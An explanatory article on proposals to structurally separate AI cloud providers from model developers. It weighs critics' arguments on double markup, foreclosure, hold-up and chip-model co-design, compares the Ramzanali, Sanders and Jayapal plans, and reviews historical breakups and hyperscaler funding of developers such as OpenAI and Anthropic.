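# Criticisms of structural separation for AI cloud and model markets

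## What would structural separation change, and who opposes it?

Structural separation is a rule that forbids a company from owning businesses at two specified stages of a supply chain. Congress has used it for more than a century. The Hepburn Act of 1906 kept railroads out of coal mining, and the Banking Act of 1933, better known as Glass-Steagall, split commercial banks from securities firms. Scholars and think tanks have discussed a similar rule for AI since at least 2023, and in 2026 two members of Congress proposed plans that they also called structural separation. In the simplest version, a company that rents out computing power from its data centers (a cloud provider) could not also own a company that trains general-purpose AI models (a model developer). The rule would most affect Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers, which the industry calls hyperscalers.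 They would face divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of a business.

### From chips to applications

Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, describes the AI industry as a stack of four layers, each of which depends on the one beneath. At the bottom are specialized chips, where Nvidia dominates. Cloud providers put those chips into data centers and rent out the capacity. Model developers use that capacity twice, first to train a model and then to run it for users. At the top are applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, which companies build on the models. The hyperscalers have a place at every layer:

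| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Nova; $8 billion invested in Anthropic | Alexa |
| Microsoft | Maia 100 | Azure | Nearly $14 billion invested in OpenAI | Copilot, Office |
| Google (Alphabet) | Tensor Processing Units | Google Cloud Platform | Gemini; at least $2 billion invested in Anthropic | Search, Gmail |

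Ramzanali's investment figures, from September 2025, show two different ties between cloud and model businesses. Google wholly owns the business that makes Gemini, but it held only about 14 percent of Anthropic. A rule about ownership might cover the first tie but not the second.

Smaller cloud providers also have mixed interests. In 2025, the investors in CoreWeave, an AI cloud provider, included Nvidia and OpenAI, and its customers included Microsoft, OpenAI and Alphabet.

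### Forms of separation

Structural separation can refer to rules with very different effects on a company such as Amazon. A ban on cloud providers selling models would let Amazon keep AWS but make it give up Nova. A spin-off of the cloud business would make AWS an independent company and leave Nova with Amazon. A ban on cloud providers investing in model developers would let Amazon keep both but require it to sell its Anthropic shares.

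AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists the model ban and the cloud spin-off as possible forms of separation. Its version of an investment ban would apply to chip designers, not cloud providers. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a Senate candidate's platform, makes a narrower demand that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta divest "controlling interests" in frontier developers, meaning those with the most capable models. That wording would cover Gemini but not a 14 percent stake that carried no control.

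An objection to one form of separation may not apply to another. The worry that independent developers would lose hyperscalers' money applies to a ban on investment, but a spin-off of AWS would not by itself stop Amazon from buying shares in Anthropic.

### What the live proposals would forbid

Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center, has written the most detailed text. His paper includes a sample bill, the Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act. Section 101 would make it unlawful, twelve months after enactment, for a covered cloud provider to own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a line of business that develops, sells, makes available or uses an AI model, an AI application or software sold as an online service. The definition of a covered provider also includes any company that owns one, so Amazon counts as well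 as AWS. The bill has no size threshold, so the ban would apply to CoreWeave as well as the hyperscalers.

This goes much further than banning clouds from owning model developers. Amazon sells Alexa and Microsoft sells Office as an online service, so neither could comply just by selling its model business. Each would have to separate its cloud business from the rest of the group. Ramzanali clearly intends this, since he describes Amazon selling shares in AWS and would bar the two companies from sharing staff or directors afterwards. Read literally, the clause would also cover Bedrock, the AWS service that offers other companies' models, because it makes AI models available to customers. The only exception is for AI that a cloud provider uses solely to improve its own operations and does not offer to customers.

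Private clouds are exempt, so Meta could keep building data centers for its own use. Ramzanali acknowledges that this leaves some vertical integration (one company owning successive stages of the chain) in place. The exemption also seems to let hyperscalers avoid separation. Google could apparently keep both Gemini and its data centers if it stopped renting the data centers to outsiders, which would leave independent developers with fewer suppliers than they have now.

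The sample bill, a scholar's draft with no legal force, sets the threshold for control at 25 percent of a company's stock, profits, assets on dissolution or board appointments, and adds a broader test of practical control. A smaller stake still counts as a beneficial interest if it gives the holder access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Whether Alphabet could keep its stake in Anthropic would therefore depend on the rights attached to its shares, and a purely passive holding would probably be allowed. Section 102, a non-discrimination rule, covers supply contracts. It would ban volume discounts, committed-spend discounts, cloud credits and priority for affiliates when capacity is scarce. A developer could still sign a ten-year contract with a cloud provider, but without the discounts now offered for such commitments.

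Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a different approach in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill. Most of the bill concerns a tax payable in shares. A company with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts would issue enough new stock to give the Treasury half of its equity. The separation requirement, in the final section (section 4), would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days from enactment to make each such company give up every business that is not an AI business.

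The bill defines an "AI business" to include AI data centers, the computing equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of any model whose training took at least 10^25 operations, a threshold meant to pick out very large models. Amazon would have to separate its AI operations from its retail business, but the resulting AI company could own both the data centers and its Nova models. Despite its heading, then, section 4 does not separate cloud from models, and arguments for keeping the two together hardly apply to it. It might instead split AWS itself, because ordinary storage in an older building would fall outside the definition of an AI data center. A data center meets that definition if it trains or runs models at scale, or if it exceeds 20 megawatts and has either very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling.

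Section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill introduced by Sanders would bar an AI company from holding equity in a non-AI business, lending to one or otherwise financing one. An AI company also could not share an officer or director with a company outside the AI category, enter a joint venture with one, or be "held by" any entity that has another line of business. The bill gives no percentage for "held." If the word covers minority holdings, Amazon could not keep even a small stake in Anthropic while it remained a retailer, though an AI-only successor that owned the data centers might be able to. The section has no provision on supply contracts. The bill is not law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

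Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington proposes separating AI infrastructure from models. Her National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, much as national banks do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and the rule is meant to cover chip companies as well as cloud providers. Chartered companies also could not take part in search or social media, or own retail, banking or pharmaceutical businesses. Jayapal's reasons go beyond competition among developers. In her Capitol Forum op-ed, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she argues that a split from Big Tech would keep AI from being "baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses" and would let more responsible models emerge.

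Her plan explicitly covers minority stakes, since it would prohibit cross-equity stakes. It would also prohibit interlocking boards and exclusive bundling deals. The bundling ban might cover a contract that ties a developer to a single cloud, but Broadband Breakfast describes no limit on ordinary long-term supply contracts.

*Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reported that on December 1, 2026, three days before it was published, an interviewer asked Jayapal whether AWS would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems and divest one. She said it would. Amazon has its headquarters in her district. Her answer makes her intention clear, but not how the separation would work legally. The plan does not define "AI company," and much depends on that definition. If AWS needed a charter as an infrastructure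 company, the ban on retail would seem to require Amazon to divest AWS entirely. If only model developers needed a charter, Amazon could keep its retail business and its cloud and divest Nova. Google's position would be harder, because the ban on search would separate Gemini from Google's main business even if Google gave up its cloud.

Jayapal's plan, like Ramzanali's, has no legal force. She released it on October 1, 2026, as a legislative framework, an outline that still has to be turned into a bill.

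### The supporters' case

Supporters argue that hyperscalers have a conflict of interest: they sell computing power to independent developers, invest in some of them and compete with them, so they have reason to favor their own products and investments. Supporters fear foreclosure, in which an integrated company helps its own product by refusing to supply a rival or supplying it on worse terms. Ramzanali's most concrete evidence comes from a January 2025 FTC report, which found that hyperscalers gave better prices to business partners, especially developers in which they had invested, and that one hyperscaler put a startup behind a large AI partner when chips were scarce. Both findings concern partners, not models that the hyperscalers own, so they support a ban on investment more directly than a ban on ownership. Supporters add that customers have few alternatives. Ramzanali credits Amazon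 with 31 percent of worldwide cloud revenue, Microsoft with 24 percent and Google with 11 percent. He labels these shares as fourth-quarter 2024, but the market research release he cites is dated February 1, 2024, so they describe 2023 at the latest and are about three years old. Their total of 66 percent is also close to the shares he gives for the top three American broadband providers (68 percent) and the top three airlines (63 percent). The case for separation therefore depends more on the combination of concentration and conflict of interest than on concentration alone.

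### The critics and their targets

Some opponents have a direct stake in the outcome. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice are trade associations whose members have long included Amazon and Google. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists hyperscalers among its financial supporters. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group in Portland, Oregon, discloses in its papers that it receives corporate funding, including from firms with an interest in the questions it studies. The R Street Institute and TechFreedom are Washington think tanks that generally favor light regulation of technology. Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes on antitrust and innovation.

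Supporters of separation deserve the same scrutiny. The opening pages of Ramzanali's paper list no funder. Ramzanali thanks Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt there, and later cites both among the experts who have discussed or called for separation, so those endorsements are not fully independent of one another. Such connections do not refute an argument on either side, but they matter most for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as how much a hyperscaler saves by designing chips, data centers and models together.

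It is harder to establish what the critics oppose than who pays them, because much of their writing defends vertical integration or AI partnerships in general. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the center-right American Action Forum, criticizes the Sanders bill but never mentions section 4. It objects to the government's half share and the board seats that come with it, arguing that officials would pick winners, firms would court the White House instead of customers, and a single public owner with a seat in every boardroom could lead rivals to coordinate. A reader could accept all of these objections and still favor splitting AWS from Nova.

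The fight over the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which Jayapal introduced in 2021, is a closer match. The bill sought to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create a conflict of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but Congress did not pass it. CCIA and NetChoice opposed it, along with other bills in the same package. Ramzanali modeled his section 101 on the bill and thinks it would probably have applied to the hyperscalers' ownership of their clouds. Objections to structural separation as a tool therefore apply here too, but objections based on the facts of online shopping or search do not, since renting out servers is a different business.

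Other texts respond to regulators' requests for information rather than to proposed rules. NetChoice, for example, filed a comment when the FTC asked about cloud providers' business practices. Readers can learn little about any particular remedy from such general opposition to new competition rules.

Defenses of AI partnerships are the hardest criticisms to classify. Critics who praise what Microsoft and OpenAI achieved together are citing two separately managed companies working under a contract. This example counts against a ban on investment, because Microsoft's money was part of the arrangement. But it is a weak defense of common ownership and may even support separation, since it suggests that a cloud provider and a model developer can work closely together without one owning the other.

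## What would be lost if cloud providers could not own model developers?

If Microsoft and OpenAI could achieve so much under a contract, the case for common ownership has to rest on benefits that contracts cannot provide. Critics of separation have mostly described these benefits in general terms. ITIF's *Comments to the US Department of Justice Antitrust Division* (2024) argues that a cloud provider with its own model can combine the two products to lower costs, and that it has strong reasons to maintain every layer because a failure in one can spread to the rest. ITIF gives no figures. It was criticizing regulators who want "mix-and-match" competition between layers, not a law that would break companies up.

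Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) answered the same Justice Department request in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, opposing closer merger scrutiny of deals such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic. They argued that a hyperscaler's infrastructure lets a startup grow faster and more cheaply, and that a stake in the startup can protect investments that pay off only with that partner. High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad*, a developer's blog post, argues directly against separating cloud providers, but it concerns ordinary cloud services and does not discuss AI models.

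According to these texts, cloud providers' ownership of model developers could have three benefits. Prices could be lower because one profit margin would replace two. Investing in equipment that suits only one partner could be safer. Engineering could also improve if one company designed chips, data centers and models together.

### One margin or two

A double markup arises when two companies with market power each add a margin to the same product. Each sets its margin without considering the sales the other loses as a result.

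Suppose demand for a model follows P = 100 - Q, where P is the price per unit of use and Q is the number of units sold. Computing power costs 20 per unit, and the developer has no other costs. A monopolist that owns both the cloud and the model maximizes its profit, (P - 20) × Q, by selling 40 units at 60, and earns 1,600. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, is 800.

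If the company is split in two, the developer pays the cloud provider a wholesale price w for computing power and sells (100 - w)/2 units. The cloud provider knows this and chooses w to maximize (w - 20) × (100 - w)/2, which gives a wholesale price of 60. The developer adds a margin of 20 and sells 20 units at 80. The cloud provider earns 800 and the developer 400, so their joint profit falls to 1,200, and consumer surplus falls to 200.

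| Arrangement | Wholesale price | Final price | Units | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated monopolist | None | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Two separate monopolists | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Competing clouds, one developer | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Two monopolists with a fixed fee | 20 plus the fee | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

The loss disappears without common ownership if competition among clouds lowers the wholesale price to 20. It also disappears if the cloud sells computing power at cost and collects its profit as a fixed fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 would leave both companies better off than they were with two margins. Section 102 of Ramzanali's sample bill, which would ban volume discounts, could prevent this arrangement. A fixed fee works much like a volume discount because the average price falls as the customer buys more.

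The double-markup argument therefore requires clouds to have market power, which many critics deny. ITIF says the cloud market has "numerous players" in the same filing that praises integration for reducing costs. ICLE, in a 2023 response to the FTC, described cloud infrastructure as "teeming with competition." Manne, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) repeated the phrase in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, submitted to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). ICLE's best evidence is a study of AWS by the economists Byrne, Corrado and Sichel. They found that the quality-adjusted price of computing fell by about 5 percent a year from 2009 to 2013 and by 10.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2016, after Microsoft began to post its own prices online. But stronger price competition among clouds leaves less margin for integration to remove.

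Critics could take a middle position, that some double markup survives even when a cloud earns no excess profit. Data centers have large fixed costs, so the cloud must charge more for an extra hour of computing than that hour costs it to supply. The CMA also provisionally found that AWS and Microsoft had consistently earned more than their cost of capital. Manne, Albrecht and colleagues accept the observation but attribute the profits to risk and innovation. High Scalability opposes separation but calls the market an oligopoly in which the three leaders have little incentive to drive costs down.

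Two features of the AI business further reduce the saving from common ownership. First, *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) reported that developers generally sold access to their models at a loss, and a developer that sells below cost adds no second margin. (The Brussels think tank CERRE published the paper, and Amazon, Microsoft and two telecom regulators supported the project.) Second, when chips are short, the price of computing power partly reflects what other customers would pay for it. A cloud provider that gave capacity to its own model at cost would lose those sales, so common ownership would not make scarce computing power cheap.

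### When refusing a rival pays

Supporters of separation reply that a cloud with market power can also use it to hurt competing developers. Suppose a cloud earns 10 on each unit it sells to a rival developer, and 30 on each unit of demand that shifts to its own model when the rival cannot serve it. If the cloud refuses to supply 100 units, it gives up 1,000, so refusal is profitable only if more than a third of those units shift to its own model. If 20 shift, it gains 600 and loses 400 overall. If 50 shift, it gains 1,500 and is 500 better off.

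Access to other clouds lowers that share, because a rival that moves its work elsewhere keeps its customers. Suppose half of the rival's demand would shift if the rival had no other cloud to use, but it can replace 80 of the 100 units at other clouds. Half of the remaining 20 units, or 10, would then shift. The cloud would gain 300 and lose 1,000.

Meyers and Bourreau offer some support for this. They list 13 developers, eight of which used at least two clouds, and they found little evidence that hyperscalers had unduly constrained developers' choices. But they also warn that a developer that adapts a model with one cloud's proprietary tools may get access only to the model's outputs, which would prevent it from running the model elsewhere, even if it has a contract with a second cloud.

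A chip shortage strengthens the supporters' case. A cloud that refuses to serve a rival can sell the capacity to someone else, so it loses little or nothing, while the rival finds that other clouds are full. Almost any shift in demand then makes refusal profitable. The startup in the FTC's report lost its place in the queue during such a shortage.

Double markup and foreclosure tend to rise and fall together. If clouds compete hard and have spare capacity, separation would raise prices little and prevent little foreclosure. If competition is weak or capacity is scarce, both effects would be larger, and we cannot tell from theory alone which would outweigh the other.

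### Investments that suit one partner

Economists call the second problem hold-up. Suppose a cloud provider spends 100 on a data center designed around one developer's model. That developer would pay 150 to use it, but any other customer would pay only 60. Once the provider has built it, the developer can threaten to leave and offer 70, and the provider will accept because no one else will pay more than 60. A provider that foresees this loss will not build the data center. If one company owns both the cloud and the developer, it avoids this problem because the two don't have to bargain over the price.

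Manne, Auer and colleagues suggest that Amazon's stake in Anthropic might prevent hold-up, citing a 1986 paper by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. Grossman and Hart argued that when a contract cannot list every right that matters, buying the asset gives the buyer control over whatever the contract leaves out. Yet Manne, Auer and colleagues also say in the ICLE filing that Amazon's stake should not worry regulators because it brings no control. These two points are in tension, because the Grossman-Hart solution depends on control. A minority shareholder gets weaker protection, since it recovers only part of whatever its partner gains at its expense. With a 14 percent stake, like Google's in Anthropic, it would recover 14 cents of each dollar.

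A long contract with a guaranteed minimum payment, which Ramzanali's bill would still allow, protects a cloud provider more directly than owning a model developer does. Contracts work less well when neither side can specify in advance what it will need, such as when engineers design a chip for models that don't exist yet.

### Designing chips and models together

Google is the best test of designing models and infrastructure together. It trains and runs Gemini on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) in its own data centers, according to *AI Integration and Modularization*, an analysis in the business newsletter Stratechery. How much Gemini gains from this is much less clear. Stratechery says that Gemini 1.5's ability to take in 2 million tokens (pieces of text) at once "almost certainly required joint innovation" between the infrastructure and model teams, but this is a commentator's inference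 from the finished product.

The inference draws on business scholar Clayton Christensen's theory that while a product is not yet good enough for its customers, companies that design its parts together can get more out of the technology than companies that assemble standard parts. Stratechery doubts that this advantage will decide the outcome in AI. It expects customers to treat models as nearly interchangeable and companies that sell widely at one layer to benefit most.

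The case for designing chips and data centers together has firmer support. Manne, Albrecht and colleagues quote the CMA as saying that custom hardware allows "systems-level optimisation" and so lowers costs. But separating clouds from models would not prevent this. Amazon could still own both AWS and its Trainium chips, and Google could still own both its cloud and its TPUs. Similarly, High Scalability's main example of the benefits of integration is Nitro, a combination of hardware and software that AWS designed to run its servers faster and more securely, and AWS could keep Nitro after giving up Amazon's Nova models. The example is a stronger argument against Ramzanali's bill, which would also stop AWS from selling software as an online service.

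Google would lose the internal link between TPUs and Gemini, though a contract might replace part of it. Meyers and Bourreau report that Anthropic, AI21 and Midjourney have all used Google's chips. But helping to design the next chip, unlike renting one, may require a developer to reveal its plans for unreleased models. Independent developers have good reason to withhold those plans from a supplier that sells a competing model. Separation would remove that reason, so it could make joint design easier for Anthropic while making it harder for Gemini's developers.

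Sales put a rough limit on how much common ownership can be worth. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on access to models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Google may well spend less than either competitor to answer a query, which market shares would not show. But any gains from integration have not stopped Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which has a hyperscaler parent, from outselling it.

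### What earlier separations did

Critics can also cite a large body of research on other industries. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, reviewed studies of when companies bring an activity in-house and what then happens to prices, quantities, investment and profits. They concluded that vertical integration usually benefited consumers as well as companies, and that legal restrictions on it, such as state laws that kept oil refiners from running gas stations, usually hurt consumers. They acknowledged that some studies handled statistical problems poorly but judged the overall evidence strong.

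Lafontaine and Slade's survey is a good reason to put the burden of proof on supporters of separation, but it is a weaker guide to AI. Companies tend to integrate where they expect it to work, and a gas station does not supply its owner's competitors with something they need to survive. Lafontaine and Slade also counted contracts as ordinary market transactions and compared them with ownership. Their results are therefore of little use for comparing ownership with a close partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI, which would probably replace it.

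Some governments have made telephone companies separate their retail businesses from the networks that competitors depend on. In *Vertical Separation of Telecommunications Networks*, Crandall, Eisenach and Litan (2010) examined Australia, Italy, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which had all done this since 2002, and found no sign that separation had improved broadband subscriptions or investment. *Did Separating Openreach from British Telecom Benefit Consumers*, an article in the journal *World Competition*, reported that prices fell in Britain, but customer satisfaction also fell and investment in newer networks lagged behind that of comparable countries.

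A similar slowdown would be harmful in AI, where cloud providers were set to invest about $250 billion in 2025, according to Meyers and Bourreau. But the telecom cases differ from the AI proposals in two ways. Most of these countries required functional separation, in which one company keeps both businesses but runs them apart. BT, for example, continued to own Openreach. Regulators had also made telephone companies rent their lines to competitors, which can discourage investment by itself. Crandall and colleagues also had only a few years of data, and networks take longer than that to build.

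The breakup of the Bell System was a true divestiture. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984, after the U.S. government accused it of using its telephone network to exclude competitors. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that the breakup increased telecommunications patenting by American inventors by 19 percent and made it more diverse. Companies unrelated to Bell drove the increase. Bell's successors patented less but produced no fewer top inventions.

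This is the strongest historical evidence against the critics' common warning that a breakup would reduce innovation. How well it applies to AI depends on how much exclusion a breakup would end. Bell controlled most of the country's local telephone lines, so equipment makers it shut out had few other customers. Anthropic and OpenAI can already buy from several clouds, so a breakup would remove fewer barriers for them. The researchers themselves write in ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) that a breakup has "potentially enormous costs" and makes sense only if the benefits are substantial and no cheaper measure can achieve them.

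### Equal terms instead of a breakup

A non-discrimination rule would be less disruptive than separation. Google would keep Gemini and its TPUs but would have to offer other developers the same prices, chips and service that Gemini receives. Nobody would have to divide staff, contracts or data centers, and Google's engineers could keep designing chips and models together. If favoritism later proved rare, Congress could repeal the rule far more easily than it could reassemble a divided company.

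Supporters of separation doubt that regulators could enforce equal treatment. Even pricing would be hard to police. In the example above, a cloud provider could charge everyone 60 for computing power, including its own model business. A rival would have to pay the full 60, but the integrated company would be paying itself, and its true cost would still be 20. If both sold their models at 60, the integrated company would earn 40 on each unit and the rival would earn nothing. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set the price of computing power or check the margin on every model.

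Equal quality of service is even harder to enforce, because a cloud can favor its own model through earlier access to new chips, faster repairs or a better place in the queue. Ramzanali and Rajan describe a similar problem between models and applications. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would cut off direct access to some Claude models. The cutoff was obvious, but if Anthropic had only slowed the service, Windsurf might have struggled to prove it. Even so, Ramzanali and Rajan recommend a neutrality rule for model developers, backed by disclosure requirements, rather than a ban on their owning applications. For clouds, Ramzanali wants both separation and non-discrimination.

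Experience with utilities gives some support to separation. *Vertical separation* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, cites several studies in which integrated companies tended to foreclose competitors when no regulator restrained them. The OECD's *Restructuring Public Utilities* (2001) recommends that governments opening utilities to competition seriously consider stronger forms of separation. Neither settles whether separation is better than a well-enforced rule, since the studies Oxera cites concern unregulated companies. Oxera also notes that France, Spain and the Netherlands considered separating their telecom companies but did not.

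Some critics of separation cannot offer non-discrimination rules as the alternative because they oppose those too. Manne, Albrecht and colleagues urged the CMA not to impose conduct requirements on AWS and Microsoft because they feared the requirements would ban discounts that help customers. Separation would not make such rules unnecessary, since an independent AWS would still have reason to treat large customers better than small ones.

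## Can independent developers raise money and compete without separation?

Critics also argue that separation would cut independent developers off from the companies most willing to fund them. Amazon expects capital investments of about $220 billion in 2026, mostly for AWS and generative AI, and Microsoft expects about $175 billion, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (Lu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. About two-thirds of Microsoft's spending goes on short-lived equipment, mainly processors.

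Estimates of the cost of training a frontier model vary because they count different things. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly launched its chatbot in January 2025 on a few million dollars. Barnett (2026) reports in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that analysts who included development and infrastructure put the total near $500 million.

Computing contracts give a better idea of what it now costs to stay at the frontier, though they cover running models as well as training them. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for capacity through May 2029. Its deals with Google and Amazon are larger, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary on the company's finances by capefearadvisors.

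### Shares for computing power

Much of the hyperscalers' money comes with a purchase agreement. Lu reports these figures for the largest deals:

| Investor | Developer | Investment | Developer's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13 billion committed since 2019, $11.9 billion of it paid by June 2026 | $250 billion of Azure services |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion announced in February 2026 | Multi-year partnership |
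| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion earlier, $5 billion announced in April 2026, up to $20 billion more later | At least $100 billion on AWS over ten years |

Suppose a cloud provider pays 10 for new shares in a developer, and the developer agrees to spend that 10 on the provider's computing power. If the computing power costs 6 to supply, the provider has in effect bought the shares for 6 and can outbid an ordinary investor who thinks they are worth 8. The developer raises more than anyone else would pay, but it has to spend the money at one cloud. If a competing cloud would have charged 7 for the same capacity, the developer would have done better to take the ordinary investor's 8, buy the capacity for 7 and keep the remaining 1. The provider's advantage also disappears when chips are short, because it could have sold the capacity to someone else for 10.

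Developers' purchase commitments to cloud providers are much larger than the providers' investments in them. Amazon's $33 billion investment in Anthropic, if paid in full, would cover a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI is about 5 percent of what OpenAI has committed to spend on Azure. The developers have to get the rest from customers and other investors.

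Cloud providers also earn a lot as suppliers. Lu reports that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about twice what it had invested in OpenAI since 2019. That figure includes a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as payments for computing. In the next quarter Microsoft received another $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop 2026). A cloud provider barred from owning shares in a developer would still have good reason to want its business.

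### Barnett's defense of partnerships

Barnett gives the fullest defense of these deals. He argues that platforms are best at supplying money and infrastructure, while smaller developers are better at innovation, so a partnership lets each side specialize. Venture capitalists may be unwilling to risk billions on a company with no proven business model, and such a company cannot easily sell shares to the public. Without Microsoft, he writes, OpenAI "might still be a relatively unknown startup."

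He is criticizing the antitrust agencies that investigated these partnerships, and his argument does not apply well to separation. He warns that obstacles to partnerships would push model development inside the platforms, since only they could afford it. A separation law would also forbid that in-house development. And if large platforms really are worse at innovation than specialists, making Google give up Gemini might do little harm to innovation.

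Most of Barnett's evidence comes from Crunchbase, a database of startup funding. Microsoft and its venture capital arm took part in about 132 investments in generative AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025. Some went to competitors of OpenAI, such as Mistral and Inflection. Barnett interprets these investments as hedging by a company unsure where the profits would end up. Alphabet backed 136 AI companies, only two of which (Anthropic and AI21) were model developers.

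Barnett says that 13 large technology companies invested in 648 AI firms, but he adds up each investor's list, so AI21, which five of them backed, is counted five times. He also gives two different figures for the number of AI companies Microsoft invested in, about 96 in his text and 25 in his table. More importantly, these counts don't show how concentrated the money is. Barnett lists 26 funding rounds of at least $100 million that Microsoft joined, and OpenAI's four rounds account for about two-thirds of the money that all investors put into the 26.

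His appendix lists 17 actions by American, British and European authorities. Several ended without enforcement, but some of those ended over jurisdiction. Britain's CMA closed its review of Alphabet's investment in Anthropic because the deal did not count as a reportable merger. Germany's authority dropped its review of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff because the deal fell below a turnover threshold, and neither authority found that the deal it reviewed was harmless.

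Barnett's central factual claim is that the partnerships are generally not exclusive. OpenAI could buy computing power from other clouds before it could sell its models through them. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's only cloud supplier in January 2025 and gave up its right of first refusal that October. But Microsoft (2025) announced in January that OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, would remain exclusive to Azure. Under the October terms, OpenAI could develop products with other companies, but any resulting API products still had to run on Azure. A competing cloud could therefore rent servers to OpenAI but could not offer OpenAI's API to its own customers.

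That restriction was still in force at the end of 2025, when Barnett's information stops, but it ended in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that month that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology, which runs through 2032, would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure in most cases, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

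The new terms make Barnett's description more accurate than it was when he wrote it. They are also evidence that a developer can negotiate an end to exclusivity without a law requiring it. It is hard to know how much regulators contributed, since the FTC, the CMA and the European Commission had all examined the partnership by then.

### Would separation cut off the money?

The answer depends on what the law forbids. Abdul for Senate's demand would leave most of these investments alone, since few of them carry control. Microsoft held 27 percent of OpenAI in April, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, so under Ramzanali's sample bill it would have to sell some shares to get under the 25 percent threshold. Amazon could probably keep its stake in Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) put in the mid-to-high teens, if the stake were passive, but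 the bill would stop Amazon from adding discounted computing power to a deal. Jayapal's plan most threatens this source of money because it would prohibit cross-equity stakes of any size.

The U.S. government has already proposed and abandoned one investment ban. In October 2024, the Justice Department asked the court in its search case against Google to make the company sell its stakes in AI developers and buy no more. In 2025 it asked only for advance notice of new investments, according to Barnett.

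Developers find other investors as they grow. Microsoft was the only investor in OpenAI's $10 billion round in 2023, but Barnett lists 15 investors in a 2024 round and 16 in a 2025 round. Particle News reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring of 2026 at a valuation of about $965 billion, when its revenue was running at $47 billion a year.

On November 19, Anthropic went public and sold about $81 billion of shares, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is more than twice what Amazon has invested in Anthropic or offered it. If Anthropic received all of the money, it would cover about three years of the company's commitments to SpaceX and AWS. Barnett's doubt that a model developer could raise money on the stock market no longer holds for the largest developers.

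The criticism may still hold for the next entrant. The public bought shares in a company that already had tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and Amazon and Google had helped pay for its growth. OpenAI had nothing comparable to show investors in 2019. A ban on hyperscaler investment would hurt companies at that stage most, so it might protect OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors.

A forced sale could also make it harder for established developers to raise money. At a valuation of $965 billion, a 15 percent stake in Anthropic is worth about $145 billion, far more than the company sold in November. If Amazon had to sell that much within twelve months, it would compete with Anthropic for investors' money. Congress could reduce the problem by allowing more time or by letting Amazon distribute the shares to its own shareholders.

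Hyperscalers' own model businesses would need new funding too. Google can fund Gemini from its advertising profits, which an independent Gemini would lose. Anthropic's share sale suggests that a developer of that size would find investors, though they would probably expect returns sooner than Google does. Amazon's Nova would find it harder to raise money.

### How easy is entry?

Many critics who stress the need for hyperscalers' money also say that new competitors enter easily. CCIA's *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025) counted at least 94 companies that had developed more than 250 foundation models (large general-purpose models) since 2018, with over half of the models under open licenses. CCIA took DeepSeek's low training costs as a sign that smaller companies could now compete with established leaders. But Barnett preferred the $500 million estimate for DeepSeek and concluded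 that entry remains "highly capital-intensive."

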